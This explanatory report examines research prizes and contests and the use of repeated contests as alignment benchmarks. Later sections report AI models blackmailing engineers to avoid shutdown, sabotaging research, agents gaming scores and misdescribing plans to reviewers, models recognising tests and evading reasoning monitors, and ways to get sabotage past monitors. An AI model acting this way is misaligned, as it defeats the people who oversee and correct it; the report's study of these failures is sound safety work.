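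| What happened as PaLM models got larger | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Performance kept getting worse | 4 |
| Performance got worse, then recovered | 6 |
| Performance improved throughout | 1 |

Adding one worked example to the question ended the steady decline on the remaining four tasks, but often the largest model still did only about as well as the smallest. GPT-4 did well on several tasks, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model on the one with famous quotations.

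One of the third prizes looks too small in hindsight. It went to a task that told models to copy or capitalise some text and ignore any instructions inside it. Above a certain size, models became more likely to follow those instructions. The task tested a simple form of prompt injection, which Gray Swan's contests later paid people to attempt on AI agents. The panel gave it the same $5,000 as a task about rounding numbers. Tests on private models could confirm that both effects were real, but couldn't show which would matter in three years.

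The Inverse Scaling Prize organisers released the winning questions. This let other researchers repeat the tests, but it also made later results harder to interpret, because a developer could train a model on the questions. A reader of *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* suggested keeping half of the tasks secret for testing future models.

SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety opened in March 2024, also paid for benchmarks. It named four judges and offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for tests of robustness, monitoring, alignment and other uses of machine learning for safety. Entries had to measure safety separately from general ability, since otherwise a developer could raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. Entrants also had to publish their code and data unless the material was dangerous.

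A panel can check that a benchmark runs and measures what its makers intended, but it has to guess whether other researchers will use it. An organiser could avoid some of the guessing by paying half of each prize immediately and the other half two years later if people outside the winning team have adopted the benchmark by then.

### How far researchers agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often safety researchers agree about proposals. They had an AI model write 135 proposals, and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with one other person. Baig and colleagues then checked how often researchers from different discussion pairs preferred the same proposal:

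| Judgments compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

Researchers choosing at random between two proposals would agree 50% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion involved strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was confident and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with those choices 77% of the time. A prize panel should expect less agreement, because it cannot discard the entries it finds hard to compare.

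Judges who often disagree may still have some ability to pick the better proposal. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each judge picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 53% would then mean that each judge is right about 62% of the time, and a majority of five such judges would be right about 72% of the time. This reading is optimistic, because a true agreement rate of 50% could easily produce a result of 53%, and because judges with similar training will share some mistakes, which voting cannot remove.

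Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed, and organisers can do something about the main causes:

- *Different expectations about facts (23%).* Researchers disagreed, for example, about whether a technique would work in new situations. A small experiment could sometimes settle this.
- *Different priorities (21%).* They gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease. An organiser can publish the weights in advance.
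- *Misreading (17%) or confusing text (6%).* Judges can put questions to the entrant before they score.

A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which seemed too little for a considered opinion. A panel with more time might judge better, but one with 197 entries and a deadline may have no longer than that for each. It should therefore use a quick first reading only to remove weak entries.

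AI models cannot yet take over the judging. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed the models' choices.

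All these figures measure agreement between people, who may agree and still be wrong. Other tests of research judgment also rely on substitutes for the truth. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores that conference reviewers gave to 1,099 machine-learning proposals. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, which its creators suspect is flawed. A direct test would be to carry out a random sample of winning and losing proposals and compare the results, but this would cost far more than the judging.

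### Prizes, grants and jobs

A sponsor that wants new research ideas can also give grants or hire people:

| | Prize | Grant | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of failed work | The entrant | The funder | The employer |
| Who can afford to take part | People with spare time, savings or other funding | Anyone who can persuade the funder first | Anyone the employer hires |
| What happens to partial results | They may stay private unless the organiser collects them | The funder can require a report | The employer decides |

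In the ELK contest, 141 of the 197 proposals earned nothing, and the average payment per proposal was about $1,400. The last round of the AI Alignment Prize paid an average of $2,000 per entry. One reader of that round's announcement had not entered because writing anything likely to win would have taken about a month, and the reader already had a job. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, another reader with other commitments asked for time to spread the work over several weeks. Longer deadlines help such people, but someone who needs an income still can't spend a month on work that may earn nothing.

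Grants can also be open to newcomers. In one call for work on testing AI systems, the funder Open Philanthropy let anyone send a short expression of interest, and expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. But applicants have to convince the funder before they do the work, which is harder without a track record.

Prizes often waste partial results, because entrants have little reason to publish a losing idea. After its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center reduced this waste by describing the main types of proposal, covering about 90% of entries, and explaining how each could fail. It left entrants to post the full versions. Prizes can also discourage people from sharing ideas during the contest. The ARC Prize (2026) paid $37,500 partway through for the best open-source entries, so that other teams could build on them. One ELK winner dealt with the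 problem privately, by asking the center to give a quarter of the money to someone whose earlier comment had helped inspire the idea.

The best argument for prizes is that they can find people a sponsor would not have thought to fund. Karnofsky wrote that the ELK contest was mostly a way for the Alignment Research Center to find people to hire, and that the center worried suitable candidates were ruling themselves out. A prize lets such people show what they can do without a reference or a job in the field, as one student did by winning the AI Alignment Prize with work done in spare hours.

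Prizes also cost little when nobody succeeds. The Inverse Scaling organisers kept $195,000 of the $250,000 they could have awarded, whereas a funder giving $250,000 in grants would have spent it all. Judges still have to read every entry, though, and one organiser of the AI Alignment Prize considered time the main resource it used.

That organiser eventually decided that beginners need gradual rewards more than a single large prize. Good ideas also need support after they win. A comment on one winning entry in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* described its idea as interesting and new but with little technical development. A sponsor could pay $1,000 for every entry that meets a modest standard, then offer the best entrants six-month grants to test their ideas. The panel would only have to decide which ideas are worth testing, and the tests would show which ones work.

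## Making the results reusable after the event

Contests differ in whether they pass on people, methods, code or data. DARPA's driving races mainly passed on people, such as the entrants who joined Google. Amazon's warehouse contests passed on some data and a method, picking items up by suction. A later DARPA contest in software security released a large amount of code.

Teams also lose much of what they learn. Von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues (2019), in *Robots Assembling Machines*, describe a 2018 contest in which robots put together a small belt drive. They warn that knowledge often disappears after an event because some people leave the team and the others struggle to publish. They knew of only one team out of 16 that had published an article about its system. Of the nine teams that answered their survey, six had competed before, but eight had built their systems from scratch.

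### Suction in Amazon's warehouse contests

After Amazon's first picking contest, in 2015, Correll and colleagues surveyed the 26 teams, and 25 replied. Eight of the nine teams that had used suction scored points, compared with only five of the 16 that had not used it.

Fingers have to press on an object from opposite sides, so the robot must know exactly where the object is and have room to reach around it, but a suction cup needs only one patch of surface. The items stood side by side with space around them, and only two of the 25 products, a wire-mesh pencil cup and a set of foam balls, were hard to hold by suction. Many teams used an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which keeps pulling in air even when the seal is poor.

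Because grasping had been made easier, finding the right item mattered more. Teams ranked perception as the hardest part of the contest, slightly ahead of grasping, and the winners wrote recognition software specifically for the event. Von Drigalski and colleagues conclude that the contest was mostly about recognising objects.

Suction was easy for other teams to adopt. Seven teams said they would use it if they built their robot again. *The ACRV Picking Benchmark* (Leitner, Tow and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best teams had almost perfect scores by 2016. Suction avoids difficult grasping, which suited Amazon because its warehouses need items moved by whatever means work. But the robots were still far from replacing people. In 2015 the best one handled about 30 items an hour and failed on 16% of them, while a person doing a harder version of the job handles about 400 an hour with few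 errors.

The contests did less for robot grasping in general. In *Research Challenges and Progress in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competitions*, Sun, Falco and colleagues (2021) describe four other contests, held between 2016 and 2020, that they helped organise. Teams got better at handling shiny cutlery, but none could properly use scissors, syringes or tongs, which a robot has to operate with its fingers while holding them. The organisers eventually dropped most of these tasks. Many solutions also depended on the team studying the objects beforehand. Entrants found shortcuts here too. Von Drigalski and colleagues report that one winning team stuck foam cubes onto every object so that its imprecise robot could hold them.

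These contests did lead to some products. The company Dorabot now sells a robot hand it entered as a prototype, and a start-up called Robotic Materials grew out of a university team.

### Reusing Amazon's task and software

Amazon's 2015 contest also led Rutgers University to publish thousands of images of the contest's products, along with each product's exact position, so that other researchers could train and test recognition software.

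The task itself was harder to reuse. Leitner and colleagues, who competed in 2016, point out that outsiders could not repeat it because the shelf was Amazon's own and the instructions for stocking it were not available. They designed a substitute task around an IKEA shelf that cost about $65. The task uses 42 products chosen to be easy to buy in most countries, printed sheets that show where to place each one, and a score averaged over three consecutive runs. They also described a complete robot system for others to compare with their own. An organiser could do most of this before the event by choosing equipment anyone can buy.

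Amazon's contest required teams to make their software and mechanical designs public. Correll and colleagues believe this deterred companies, although they had no data from the companies that stayed away. None of the 25 teams was purely commercial, and only three had a company as a partner. Several robot manufacturers were still willing to lend equipment.

The teams' use of shared software shows that publishing code isn't always enough to make it reusable. Most teams relied on free image-processing software, and Correll and colleagues doubt that anyone could have built such a robot in a few months without free tools. But none of the 11 teams that used a popular motion-planning package finished in the top three. Some teams complained that ready-made software hid functions they needed to change. Others wrote too much of their own software and had no time left to make it reliable.

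### Mapping and walking underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, produced methods that are useful outside the competition. Robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks, and scored only if they reported an object's position to within five metres. To do this, they had to make accurate maps without GPS and cross rubble and stairs, which robots also have to do in mines and damaged buildings.

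The winning team, CERBERUS, used four-legged robots. One of its members, ETH Zurich, used the same walking software to take a robot up a Swiss mountain trail. A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, came second. Its mapping software, Wildcat, is now part of scanners that Emesent sells to mines. Both groups had worked on these problems before the challenge, so the contest was only partly responsible for these results, as with driverless cars.

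### Paying teams to share at euROBIN

The euROBIN contest of November 2024 rewarded reuse directly. Its teams competed in industrial, household and outdoor leagues. From July, they could upload *modules* (software, hardware or data) for other teams to use. Uploads closed before the runs began so that nobody could pass on information from a task in progress.

Each task consisted of milestones, such as opening a dishwasher. Serra and colleagues, who organised the contest, describe the scoring:

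1. A milestone had a base score, which referees could raise by up to 20% for how well the robot performed.
2. The referees deducted penalties, for example for bumping into furniture.
3. They multiplied the result by a number between 0 and 1, which was higher if the robot worked without human control.
4. If the team had used another team's module, they multiplied the score by ten.
5. The module's developer then received 25% of that score, and the team that used it kept the rest.

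For example, suppose a milestone is worth 10 points, and nobody earns a bonus or a penalty:

| How the team completed the milestone | Points for the team | Points for developers |
|---|---|---|
| With its own modules | 10 | None |
| With one borrowed module | 75 | 25 |
| With two borrowed modules from different teams | 75 | 12.5 each |

This was a very strong incentive. Even a team whose own software never failed would earn only 10 points, so borrowing a module would earn more on average if the module worked more than two times in 15. A developer could also earn more when another team succeeded with its module (25 points) than by completing the same milestone itself (10 points).

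Such large rewards can encourage reuse for its own sake. Two teams with equally good software could have swapped modules and earned 100 points each instead of 10. A committee could remove redundant modules, but the contest mostly relied on teams' own declarations of what they had used. Most teams later favoured requiring proof.

Teams uploaded 90 modules. They preferred to reuse data, such as maps and computer models of the furniture, and often used software for recognising objects or understanding speech. They rarely borrowed software that directly controls a robot's joints, because it depends on the robot. All modules earned the same bonus, so teams had little reason to choose one that was hard to install. A few still did, including some that adopted a software library for calculating how a robot's body moves.

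Even with a tenfold bonus, about a third of respondents to a later questionnaire said their teams had used only their own modules. Teams blamed incompatible software, missing instructions and a lack of time, and some rewrote a module to understand it. Some also had proprietary code they could not share. Serra and colleagues suggest allowing agreements to share such code with selected teams only.

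They also propose larger rewards for modules that are harder to integrate, which would encourage teams to share more than maps. But if the reward depended on how many hours integration took, a developer who wrote clear instructions would earn less. It would be better to test the borrowing team's robot with and without the module and reward the improvement.

### Repairing software in the AI Cyber Challenge

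From 2023 to 2025, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in software without human help. One useful similarity between software security and AI safety is that entrants look for hidden weaknesses, and organisers can plant some to count how many entrants miss.

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Entries attacked and defended simplified programs written for the event, which ran on a special operating system. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the later challenge's winning team, describes the first contest as a proof of concept and the second as an attempt at practical impact. The first contest's scoring also had a serious flaw. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor who simulated an entry that did nothing and found that it would have come third, so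 most of the seven finalists would apparently have done better by doing nothing.

The new contest used real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The most detailed account is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a group that includes organisers and competitors. In the final, seven systems worked on code from 24 projects for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past real flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

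The organisers based the points on how much work a submission would save a software developer:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, proving that it exists | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that works and does not break the program | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a warning from another tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking everything about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

A submission made at the last minute earned half as much as an immediate one. A penalty for inaccuracy also reduced a team's points on a task by 6% if half its submissions were wrong and by 13% if 60% were. Without this penalty, Theori would have finished second.

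| Team | Final score | Correct repairs out of those submitted | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

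DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and repaired 25%. Rule changes may explain part of the gain, since the semifinal credited a repair only if the same team had also proved that the flaw existed.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, which is the strongest evidence that they could be useful outside the contest. DARPA announced 18 such flaws, of which the teams had repaired 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with 12 repaired.

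### Cost and reliability

DARPA said the teams spent an average of about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, repair, verdict or linked report as a task, so one flaw could account for several tasks. Trail of Bits, one of the most economical teams, spent about $2,100 for each correct repair, although that money also paid for its other submissions. The seven teams together spent about $359,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them repaired.

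None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and each finalist had already received $2 million, according to Trail of Bits (2025). The running costs show what someone who gets the systems free might pay to use them, but a sponsor planning a similar contest should expect to spend far more.

The ranking was also a poor guide to which methods were worth reusing. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to whether systems kept running. The network program Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once prepared for testing, which probably contributed to Trail of Bits and Theori doing worse partway through the competition. Lacrosse's system stopped working when its main scheduling computer ran out of memory.

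Zhang and colleagues ran a few standard tools on the same flaws under laboratory conditions to separate the effects of methods from those of system breakdowns. They estimate that a system applying these tools reliably would have finished in the top three. This comparison would be valuable in any contest, and organisers can make it more directly by entering a simple system of their own.

The same experiment showed that using automatic repairs without review is risky. Two general repair tools produced patches that passed every automatic test, but experts judged 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some hid the symptom without fixing the flaw, and others changed what the program did. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were incorrect.

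### What happened after the release

DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open source. Four did so on the day of the results, and the other three did so later.

Over half a year later, the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams", according to Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*. They examined the code of all seven and found three obstacles:

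- *Dependence on the contest's computers.* The systems expected cloud services that had closed after the final. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines.
- *Duplicated groundwork.* Every team had built its own software for jobs such as tracking spending and testing repairs, so each had to keep its version up to date.
- *Inseparable parts.* Nobody could combine one team's flaw-finder with another's repair tool without rewriting one of them.

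Chin and colleagues had a reason to stress these problems, since they were presenting software meant to solve them. By then, three teams had published versions that could run on one machine, and a fourth had published instructions for doing so. But teams at euROBIN had similar trouble fitting other people's software into their own systems.

Their solution, OSS-CRS, provides the shared groundwork and runs on an ordinary computer. It accepts any project in a format that more than 1,000 open-source projects already use. After moving the winning system to it, they found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. The method worked outside the contest, but Chin and several colleagues belonged to the winning team, so the result doesn't show that outsiders could have moved the system as easily.

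DARPA and ARPA-H, the US health research agency, had also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who put their systems to use after the final, about a sixth of what the top three won. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA reviewed the teams' choice of software and tracked how they dealt with its maintainers. Links with operators of infrastructure such as power and water were still at an early stage. By February 2026 the systems were finding flaws in the Linux kernel and the printing software CUPS, according to *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* reports that the foundation is also working with the winning team on OSS-CRS.

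Free software maintainers are often short of time, and a system that only reports flaws can make their work harder. Chin and colleagues note that the project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying for reports after AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers. A review by OpenSSF found that some projects had fixed flaws from the challenge before anyone reported them, probably because teams had already given the projects the testing code that exposed the flaws. OpenSSF suggests that systems check their findings against a project's rules on what counts as a security flaw before reporting anything.

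### Planning for reuse in a safety contest

Suppose an organiser wants monitors, programs that watch AI coding assistants and raise an alarm if one tries to sabotage the code. The winning monitor will do little good if only its creators can run it. Four decisions can make wider use more likely, and the organiser needs to write them all into the rules before teams start building.

The rules should require entrants to release their code, along with a licence, instructions, test results and the names of any paid services the program needs. The main drawback is that some companies will stay away, including some that build the best monitors. An organiser could let them keep their code private, in return for a smaller prize, if they publish a full description and let outsiders use the monitor for a year. Outsiders could then test the monitor but not repair or extend it, and would lose access if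 the company later withdrew it.

DARPA's finalists ran their own systems on cloud services they had set up themselves, so making installation easy would not have raised their scores. The organiser of an AI safety competition could instead test each entry on someone else's system. An outside engineer would install each monitor from the written instructions, on a different computer and with a coding assistant the monitor's creators have never seen. A monitor that catches 80% of sabotage on its creators' system and 78% on the new one should beat a monitor that catches 90% and 55%.

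This test takes staff time, and teams will put effort into instructions that could have gone into detection. A shared format for inputs and outputs reduces the work for everyone. DARPA introduced one for its final after separate arrangements for each project had caused too much work in the semifinal. The format later let Chin and colleagues apply the winning system to new projects without adapting it to each one. However, a format chosen early may exclude a good design that nobody had thought of.

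To encourage integration after the final, the organiser could withhold a third of the prize money until companies outside the team have used a monitor for six months. It should pay for confirmed cases of sabotage that the monitor finds, with deductions for false alarms, because paying for every alarm would reward teams for sending users too many reports. Small teams may need the money sooner, so part of it could cover an engineer's salary from the start.

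Funding for integration should come quickly because AI software soon becomes outdated. Zhang and colleagues note that general AI models became much better at finding and repairing flaws in early 2026, only months after DARPA's final. They expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but think combining AI with conventional tools will remain useful. Organisers should also preserve the test material and detailed records of each run, so that researchers can use them to study later systems once the winning code is outdated. DARPA kept records mainly for live monitoring and scoring, and Zhang and colleagues often could not tell from them why a system had failed.

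*Organisers should decide beforehand what is too dangerous to publish.* DARPA's contractors privately reported the real flaws found during its final to the software's maintainers, and withheld details until a repair was out or 90 days had passed. A fixed period works because maintainers can usually repair a flaw in that time, although users who don't install the repair remain exposed. A way of getting sabotage past a monitor may have no quick repair, so the organiser might need to withhold working examples for longer and give them only to affected developers, as some red-teaming contests do.

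The monitor is harder to release safely, because anyone who has a copy can practise against it in private until some form of sabotage gets through. Keeping it secret would prevent that, but it would also stop other researchers from finding its weaknesses and most companies from using it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the program and let each user train it further on private examples, so that an attacker who beats the public version can't be sure of beating the one in use. Someone with no stake in the result should decide what to release, because after the final the winners will want publicity and the companies whose models failed may want the results kept quiet.

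## Using a repeated contest as a benchmark for alignment research

A contest that sets nearly the same task every year becomes a benchmark. Laboratories report their scores when they release a model, and then start to train with the score in mind. A safety score can then rise without the models becoming much safer. Researchers have measured two ways this can happen. A more capable model may score higher with no safety work, or a laboratory may train on cases so close to the test that the improvement doesn't extend to other cases.

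### Safety scores that rise with capability

The term "safetywashing" means presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, most of them from the Center for AI Safety, checked how easily popular safety benchmarks allow it:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put all the tests on one scale.
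2. They used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of those tests on which the models differed most. This one number captured about 71% of the variation and became each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order.

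| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
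| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them as strongly adds little to an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They also found that verbal arguments about what a benchmark measures were a poor guide to how closely it tracks capability.

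Sometimes the scoring formula determined how strongly a benchmark correlated with accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and many researchers measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. A model that always states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.21, where lower is better. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a formula that measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy correlated at 20.1%.

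With 26 models, the mid-range correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value from about −6% to 64%, so Discrim-Eval may or may not be independent of capability. The high correlations are more precise, since 82% is compatible with roughly 63% to 92%.

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful for some purposes, such as using TruthfulQA to compare two ways of training the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to stop limiting a benchmark to such purposes once it becomes popular. For example, the bias benchmark BBQ includes some unambiguous questions purely for comparison. Scores on those questions had a 77% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result anyway.

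Later designs, including the SafeBench prize, were intended to control for capability. The main experiments of 2026 compared training methods on the same model, so the gains cannot be due to a larger model. But training that fits the test too closely was a problem in these experiments.

### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that leading models, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train such behaviour out of the company's own Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

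| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

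On this test alone, training on 85 million tokens of close imitations works as well as training on 3 million tokens of advice. The model trained on advice did best on a separate automated assessment that covered a wider range of misbehaviour, whereas training on imitations of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on outside audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider the imitations risky because they remove a visible symptom and leave most of the problem.

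Released models followed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on imitations of the test, and it almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The advice data worked partly because it was unlike the test and partly because Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour in the test rose from about 1% to 19%. Good reasons in the examples mattered at least as much as variety. In a related experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

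### Several tests for each failure

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

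The score combined three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so it was zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 60% but a score of 0, so an agent could not win by fitting one or two tests. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, so an agent could not win by damaging the model.

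The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants), 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. On a further benchmark that was kept for checking and not mentioned in the agents' briefing, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also did better in almost all the open-ended conversations in Petri, an automated audit, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

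When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gain did not carry over. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' findings and suggests that a repeated contest should score each failure in several ways.

In December, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The note is about research plans, so it is weaker evidence than the two experiments, but it draws on work with much more capable models than the small ones in the August study.

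These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "generalise" means something broader in some of them than in others. Chen and colleagues mostly checked whether less deception on some tests meant less deception on another. Kutasov and colleagues checked whether fewer bad choices in a few dilemmas meant less misbehaviour in general. Lindsey was describing a model's character across everything it does. Gains seem to carry over fairly well to a new test of the same failure, but much less reliably to new kinds of situation. A contest on deception can therefore support a claim about deception, but not a claim that the winning model is aligned.

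Two other findings from 2026 make it harder to predict behaviour from a score or from the training data:

- *The same training can teach different values.* Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models identical alignment training after they had read different documents about how a model should behave. The models could end up with different values, so a method that works on one company's model may not work on another's.
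- *Removing bad examples may not remove the behaviour.* Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from replies written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the replies did not stop the blackmail, but having a different model write them did.

### When AI agents compete for the score

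AI agents can also exhaust a benchmark's usefulness faster than people can. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and their best methods beat all the ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though each person could submit an idea only once and could not revise it after seeing a score.

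If 150 methods were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, luck alone would put the highest score about 8 points above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent tried to exploit the bias by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format or misdescribed a banned plan to the reviewing program.

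None of the cheating in that study produced a winning method. Researchers at Arcadia Impact had more trouble, according to *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Their agents sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and often pursued a metric that didn't capture the purpose of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred sets of jargon-filled code changes, which often misled the people who read them. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

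Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that people can already measure, and a later title for the paper replaces "Reliably" with a reference to "Well-Characterized" failures. In another experiment, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, close to the released model's 72%. But the agent was optimising for results on Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

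### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a robot in a desert race, a language model may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, found more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

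Recognising a test matters if the model then behaves differently. A model that misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but recognises 80% of test cases and behaves perfectly in those, will have a measured rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 95% of test cases, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The developer could report a fourfold improvement although the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

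A model can recognise a test and behave the same way regardless, so the system card's finding does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are wrong by any such amount. But it is hard to tell whether recognising a test has changed a model's behaviour. Researchers often look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey worries that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

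Organisers can run each case in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one that closely resembles ordinary use. If the model behaves better in the obvious version, they should distrust the benchmark's average. If it behaves the same in both, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both as tests. Organisers can also refuse to reward training that increases awareness of tests, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments on larger models.

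### Scores that depend on the set-up

A robot enters a contest as a complete machine, whereas a language model needs other software to supply instructions, tools and a memory of earlier steps. This software can greatly change the model's score. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that ARC Prize verified the perfect score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up.

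OpenAI's model was almost 9 points behind when both models used the same set-up, although comparing 100% with 79% would put it well ahead. A ranking should therefore never mix scores from the adapted and standard set-ups, though both are useful. The adapted set-up shows what the model can do when a developer builds suitable software for it, and the standard one allows a fair comparison between models.

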